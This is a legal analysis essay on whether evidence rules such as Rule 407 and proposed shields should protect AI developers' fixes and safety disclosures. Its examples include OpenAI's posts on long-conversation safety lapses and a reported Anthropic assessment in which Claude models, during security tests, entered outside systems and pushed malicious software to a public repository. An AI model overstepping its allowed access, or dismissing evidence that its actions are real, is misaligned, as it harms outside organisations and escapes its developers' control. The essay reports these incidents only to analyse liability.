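The instructions matter because a judge who admits a fix under one of the exceptions will often tell jurors not to treat it as proof of fault. In the staircase case, the instruction with an explanation reduced the fix's effect on liability but did not remove it. The simple instruction seemed to help a little, but not significantly in statistical terms. In the snowboard case, the simple instruction had no apparent effect, and the apparent benefit of the explained one was not statistically significant. A developer whose fix is admitted for a limited purpose should therefore expect it to influence some jurors' views on fault. The developer should still ask the judge to explain the reason for the limit, because asking takes almost no effort.

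### Does the rule change what companies do?

The experiments tested jurors, but the rationale for Rule 407 depends on how defendants behave, and no known field study shows that the rule leads anyone to make repairs sooner. Boyko and Vacca quote *D.L. v. Huebner*, a 1983 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that found "no empirical evidence" that people know about the rule or that it affects what they do. Carver, a trial lawyer who represents manufacturers, wrote in 2000 of a "vacuum" of hard evidence for or against the competing readings of the rule. *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a commentary on the same debate, notes that neither side has data on whether exclusion changes the conduct of mass producers.

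The objection that defendants don't know about the rule, and so can't be influenced by it, is stronger for some defendants than for others. *The Exploding Pinto* considers a homeowner whose roof drops ice on a pedestrian, and finds it plausible that most such homeowners have never heard of the rule. A large AI developer has lawyers who know it well, but an engineer who adds a filter on the day a complaint arrives may not ask them first.

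Researchers could look for an effect by comparing states with different rules. Carver reports that Rhode Island admits later fixes in both negligence and product cases, while other states exclude them in one or both. Researchers could, for example, compare how quickly landlords in different states repair stairs after a fall. This would be much harder to do for a hosted AI model, because a developer usually gives the same update to users in every state.

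Any effect may also be small. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes product liability law as encouraging new safety measures in some instances but generally falling short of what it should achieve. If the threat of damages has such uneven effects, the effect of a rule that changes the odds of paying them in some cases will be hard to detect in accident figures. Rule 407 may therefore have an effect despite the lack of evidence, but there is little basis for claiming confidently that it makes products safer.

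### Fixes that developers would have made anyway

If a developer would have added a filter anyway, excluding evidence of it hurts the plaintiff's case without making the public any safer. Boyko and Vacca discuss a clear example of this in defendants who made a change after an injury but before they knew about the injury. Fear of that plaintiff's lawsuit can't have influenced their decision.

Courts have disagreed about whether to exclude evidence of safety changes made after an injury but before the defendant knew of it. In May 1978, a two-year-old slipped into a hot spring in Oregon and suffered burns. Four months later, the property owner replaced its "HOT WATER" signs with more detailed warnings, two months before it learned of the accident. The Oregon Supreme Court let the jury hear about the new signs because the owner had not put them up in response to the injury. In Iowa, a surgeon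 began warning patients about HIV in donated blood the year after one of his patients received an infected transfusion, but before anyone knew of the infection. The Iowa Supreme Court excluded the new warnings, reasoning that the law should encourage people to make a change when they discover it is needed, whether or not they know of an injury.

McQuillan wants federal courts to require a causal connection between the plaintiff's injury and the later measure. Her model is *In re Davol*, a 2021 case about a hernia mesh implant. The manufacturer had responded to a government audit and had begun a long-term study because of a new European regulation. The judge held that Rule 407 covered neither measure because the plaintiff's injury hadn't prompted them. Without such a limit, he wrote, a measure taken ten years after an injury could qualify. He still excluded the audit response as irrelevant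 and prejudicial, but he allowed the study as evidence that the company could have done long-term testing before the plaintiff's surgery.

Routine model updates are a good test of McQuillan's proposal. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its chatbot every month. The May version gives safer answers about doses because the developer trained it on more medical text. A man took a dangerous dose in April, but the developer first hears of him in September, when he sues. Under the plain wording of Rule 407, the May version is a later measure that would have made his injury less likely, so he can't use it to prove fault. Under McQuillan's proposal he probably could, unless the judge found it irrelevant or too prejudicial. Her proposal seems to fit the rule's purpose better here, because the developer would have released the May version anyway.

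But a developer with millions of users may not need to know about this man to fear a lawsuit. If its own tests show that the chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses, it can guess that somebody has already followed that advice. It might then hesitate to make a visible correction, much as it would after a formal complaint.

Finding out why a company changed something is also expensive. A new version of a model may combine the work of many teams, each with several reasons for its changes. A judge might have to read internal messages and hear from engineers before trial to decide whether the April injury prompted any of those changes. Developers could respond by describing every update as a reaction to some reported injury, and those with the best paperwork would get the most protection. In a 1989 case about a revised aircraft manual, a federal appeals court observed that the reasons for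 such changes are usually unknown.

Judge Richard Posner took a similar view in *Kaczmarek v. Allied Chemical*. A hose had come loose and sprayed a truck driver with sulphuric acid. The company had decided before the accident to replace the hose couplings but did not do so until afterwards. Posner acknowledged a fair argument for admitting evidence of the replacement, but excluded it because he thought the considerations "too closely balanced" to justify complicating the rule with an exception. Boyko and Vacca also ultimately prefer the plain text to an inquiry into purpose. They would widen the rule to cover changes made after a product goes on sale but before the injury.

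Under Posner's decision, Rule 407 does not stop plaintiffs from using plans made before an accident. The company had decided to replace the couplings before the accident, so the rule did not protect that decision, even though the replacement itself was inadmissible. In the chatbot case, the rule likewise would not cover a March planning document that proposed safer answers about doses. The man's lawyer could use the document to show what the developer knew and was already planning in April, without having to prove why it released the May version.

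## What protects safety disclosures, and how to design more protection

Rule 407 covers a developer's fix but gives almost no protection to the developer's statements about the hazard. A jury can usually hear a safety disclosure (a developer's statement about a hazard, test result or incident), even if the developer published it the same day as the fix.

The rule against hearsay ordinarily stops a lawyer from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true. Rule 801(d)(2), as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. For a company, these include statements by people it authorised to speak and by employees about their own work, so the exemption covers both a company blog post and an engineer's message to a colleague. A judge can still exclude such a statement as irrelevant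 or too prejudicial.

A party can't use the exemption to introduce its own statements, as Indiana University Maurer School of Law explains in its material on the rule. A family suing a developer can read the developer's post to the jury as proof that the safeguards were weak, but the developer needs another route to use the same post as proof that it took care.

### Two disclosures, sentence by sentence

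OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In it, OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls and was adjusting the thresholds at which its filters block content. In federal court, Rule 407 would probably cover the controls themselves. A promise to build something is not yet a measure, but once the company has kept the promise, reading it to the jury would reveal the measure.

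Other sentences report findings. OpenAI wrote that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The company also said its filters had let some content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. Rule 407 probably doesn't cover these findings, just as it doesn't usually cover a study of an accident.

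The words most useful to a plaintiff are "We have learned over time", which introduce the finding about long conversations. They concern prior knowledge but give no date. If OpenAI knew of the weakness before Adam died in April 2025, his parents can argue that it left a known fault in place. If OpenAI learned of it from his case, the words prove little. A lawyer would treat them mainly as a lead and ask in discovery for the first test or complaint that revealed the problem.

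Some statements describe both a fix and a finding. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published in October, announced a model update. The Decoder reported that the share of acceptable answers in conversations about suicide had risen from 77 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure describes the fix, but the 77 percent figure means that the older version had failed the company's own standard in nearly a quarter of the test cases. A judge who wanted to exclude the fix and admit the finding would have to admit the first figure without the second.

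Anthropic published a franker document in September 2026, an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

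The fixes include new pre-release tests, closer monitoring and conditions for outside testing partners. The main findings are that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. An organisation whose systems a model entered could use those cards to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Only cards published before the incident would support that argument, and the earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026.

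Anthropic also wrote that it believed the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic thereby identified a precaution and came close to conceding that its absence caused the harm. Rule 407 would bar a plaintiff from using evidence that Anthropic later isolated the environments to prove fault, but it would not bar the written statement.

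### Would protection lead to more testing and candour?

An evidence shield is any rule that limits the use of a fix or disclosure against the party that made it. The case for one extends the reasoning behind Rule 407. If their findings can be used as evidence against them, developers may look for fewer hazards and publish less about the ones they find.

This argument is in one respect stronger for disclosures than for fixes. A developer that fixes a common fault avoids new claims, and that benefit often outweighs the damage to its pending cases. But it can get the same benefit by installing a filter without disclosing the fault. Publishing the finding mainly helps others, such as rival developers with the same fault and users deciding how much to trust a chatbot.

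Testing raises a similar problem. Suppose a test has a one in five chance of finding a fault, and a written finding would add $10 million to the developer's expected losses in pending cases. The test then adds $2 million in expected liability to the cost of running it. It may still be worth running, because finding a fault early can prevent later claims, but a test may not be worthwhile if the fault is rare or nobody knows how to fix it. Ignorance is only a partial defence, since negligence law also considers what a careful company would have found out, but punitive damages often depend on what the company actually knew.

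Anthropic's investigation included steps that a developer might be tempted to skip. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three incidents. It then found a fourth in transcripts it had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million, finding nothing else as serious. In July, when a lawyer thinking only about damages would have advised it to stop, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that account and said that the models' own behaviour had been misaligned.

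Anthropic went ahead without legal protection, and OpenAI published its post in the month it was sued, so fear of litigation clearly doesn't silence every developer. But these cases are weak evidence of how much that fear deters disclosure, because outsiders already knew about the harm or were going to find out. Anthropic, for example, had to tell the organisations whose systems its models had entered. A developer can more easily keep quiet about a hazard that only it knows about, and outsiders can't count the tests it decided not to run.

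One argument against a shield is that the people harmed often have no other way to prove what the company knew. A family can't rerun a developer's internal tests from two years earlier. In the Tesla case, the argument for punitive damages depended on what Tesla knew. If a shield covered internal records as well as public statements, a developer could move its most damaging material into a protected report. The developer would also have less reason to act on a finding, since a jury might never learn about it.

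Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, oppose broad immunity for AI developers but also caution against broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in safer models. A rule that excludes safety disclosures from evidence is narrower than immunity because the injured person can still sue. But if the rule also excluded every record of what the developer knew, being able to sue might not help that person much. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, which would depend heavily on the developer's records. There is therefore a fairly good argument for protecting the published disclosure, but only a weak one for protecting the records behind it.

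### How other industries protect safety reports

US law already protects several kinds of safety report. The weakest protection applies to medical devices. Under the federal regulation quoted in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.803.16*, a manufacturer's report of a death or injury is "not necessarily an admission" that the device caused it, and the manufacturer may deny that the report is an admission. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21 § 806.10* (2011) has similar wording for reports of corrections and removals, the nearest equivalent to announcing an AI fix. Neither provision requires a judge to exclude the report. Some manufacturers add their own disclaimers, like the one quoted in MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*. An AI developer could add a similar disclaimer to every blog post, but it would not keep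 the post from a jury.

Congress went further in 1998, when many computers were at risk of reading the year 2000 as 1900. It found that worries about liability discouraged companies from sharing what they knew. Under the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), a company could label a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". In private lawsuits under federal or state law, an opponent generally couldn't use a labeled statement against the company to prove that its contents were true. The protection didn't apply in government enforcement suits, and a judge could limit it in cases of bad faith or fraud.

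A law that only bars using a disclosure to prove that its contents are true leaves other uses open. In the earlier example, a model injures person A before the developer publishes anything and person B afterwards. Under a law like the 1998 act, A couldn't use the disclosure to prove that the safeguards were weak, but B could arguably use it to show that the developer knew of the weakness by the day it published.

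A stricter rule covers reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids any use of these reports in a damages suit over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a court striking both a report and the parts of an expert's declaration based on it. The law firm Cranfill Sumner reads the case law as allowing, at most, the factual parts of a report.

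This rule protects a public investigator's conclusions but not an airline's own statements. The closest AI equivalent is METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic has engaged to investigate the four incidents, but METR's report will have no such statutory protection. The hearsay rule might keep the report out of a suit against Anthropic because METR wrote it, but not if Anthropic publicly adopted the report's conclusions. A company may therefore do better in court by staying silent about an outsider's criticism than by accepting it.

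Lenders have a privilege, which is stronger than a bar on evidence because the other side can't even obtain the document. The U.S. Code's *Title 15 § 1691c–1* lets a lender that tests itself for illegal discrimination withhold the results in cases under the federal equal credit law, as long as it corrects any likely violation. CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the implementing regulation, requires at least a plan and a way to show progress, and provides that correcting a problem is not an admission. The privilege covers only newly created information, such as the results of sending in fictitious applicants. The other side can still obtain existing loan files and statistical analyses of them.

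But a lender that voluntarily publishes any part of the results loses the privilege. The law rewards testing and correction while discouraging publication. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have lost this kind of protection by publishing their findings online.

Hospitals and doctors have the widest protection. The U.S. Code's *Title 42 § 299b–21* covers analyses of medical errors that they prepare for and send to a listed patient safety organisation. The U.S. Code's *Title 42 § 299b–22* keeps those analyses out of discovery and evidence in federal and state proceedings, with narrow exceptions. Medical records and other separately kept records remain available, even if a copy goes to the organisation. According to HHS's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, the aim is to encourage people to report and analyse errors. The law also generally makes the analyses confidential.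 A similar scheme might help AI developers share near misses with one another, but users would learn very little from it.

| Protection | Can the jury treat the report as proof of the hazard? | Can the plaintiff's lawyer obtain it? | Must the company correct the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device reports | Possibly; the company may deny that it is an admission | The regulation doesn't prevent it | Not as a condition |
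| Year 2000 disclosures | Generally not | Yes | No |
| Accident board reports | No, except perhaps the factual parts | Yes | No |
| Lenders' self-tests | Not in equal credit cases | Not in equal credit cases | Yes, if a violation is likely |
| Patient safety analyses | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |

### New rules in Europe and the states

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a product is not defective for the sole reason that its maker later released a better version or an update. Because of the word "sole," a claimant could still use the update alongside other evidence, so this provision protects the developer less than Rule 407 does.

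The directive also gives developers a reason to act that Rule 407 lacks, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by the absence of a software update needed for safety, if supplying the update was within its control. Rule 407 reduces the legal risk of fixing a hazard but adds no liability for waiting. The directive doesn't extend its protection for updates to statements about hazards. It also lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible.

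In the United States, some developers must now report serious incidents to the state. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't demand them from the state. But the exemption doesn't make the reports inadmissible in court, and an injured user's lawyer could still ask the developer for a copy.

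A legal duty to report weakens the argument for a shield, much as a government order weakens the argument for protecting a fix, because the company has to act either way. But the company can still choose how much to write, and fear of a lawsuit may lead it to meet the legal minimum without reporting anything useful. The 1998 act offers one solution. A federal agency could formally designate a request for information, and nobody could then use a company's answers in a civil suit. Anyone could still use the same facts if they obtained them independently by legal means.

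### Designing a shield for AI disclosures

OpenAI's August 2025 post illustrates how a shield might work. A new law could borrow from the 1998 act by requiring the company to label the post as a safety disclosure. The shield would then cover the findings about long conversations and faulty filters. It should not cover promotional claims in the same post, such as the claim that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

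The statement "We have learned over time" is harder to classify. If the law protected findings but left statements about earlier knowledge admissible, companies would stop making such statements. It seems better to protect the whole safety account and let plaintiffs use internal records, which are usually dated, to prove earlier knowledge.

That works only if those records stay available. The Raines' lawyers would need to obtain, and be able to show the jury, OpenAI's records from before Adam's death, including tests of long conversations, user complaints, and messages between engineers. As with hospital records, copying a document into a protected report should not make the original protected too. Tests that the company ran after the injury to prepare the disclosure could be treated like a later fix, so the lawyers could obtain them but not use them to prove fault.

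A shield could also require developers to fix the hazard quickly. On September 2, a week after its first post, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It introduced them that September, but they did not directly address the weakness in long conversations. OpenAI announced a model update for that weakness on October 27, 62 days after the first post, and The Decoder reported the company's figure of over 95 percent reliability in longer conversations. OpenAI would have lost its protection under a 30-day deadline for a complete fix, but probably not under a requirement for a plan and steady progress, like the one for lenders.

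The looser requirement also suits hazards that nobody can yet eliminate. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A law that required a complete fix would not protect disclosures like this one, which other developers may need most.

A company should lose the shield if it knowingly publishes false findings, abandons the promised fix, or uses the disclosure in its own defence. The shield should also not apply to claims by people injured after publication, just as Rule 407 doesn't cover a fix made before the plaintiff's injury. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his family should be able to use the August post to show what OpenAI knew by then. This limit would leave developers some reason to keep quiet about a hazard they can't yet fix. But a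 shield that covered later injuries would let a company publish a warning that few users read and then leave the fault in place.

Who can create the protection depends on its form. The Supreme Court can amend the federal evidence rules by sending a proposal to Congress, which then has at least seven months to block it. A rule that creates a privilege takes effect only if Congress passes an act approving it. Neither kind of federal rule would bind the state court hearing the Raines' case. To protect disclosures there, California would have to change its own law, or Congress would have to pass a statute that covers state-law claims, as it did in 1998. Under such a statute, the Raines could no longer use the August post to prove that ChatGPT's safeguards were weak, but they could still show the jury any test or message from before April 2025 that proved OpenAI knew about the weakness.
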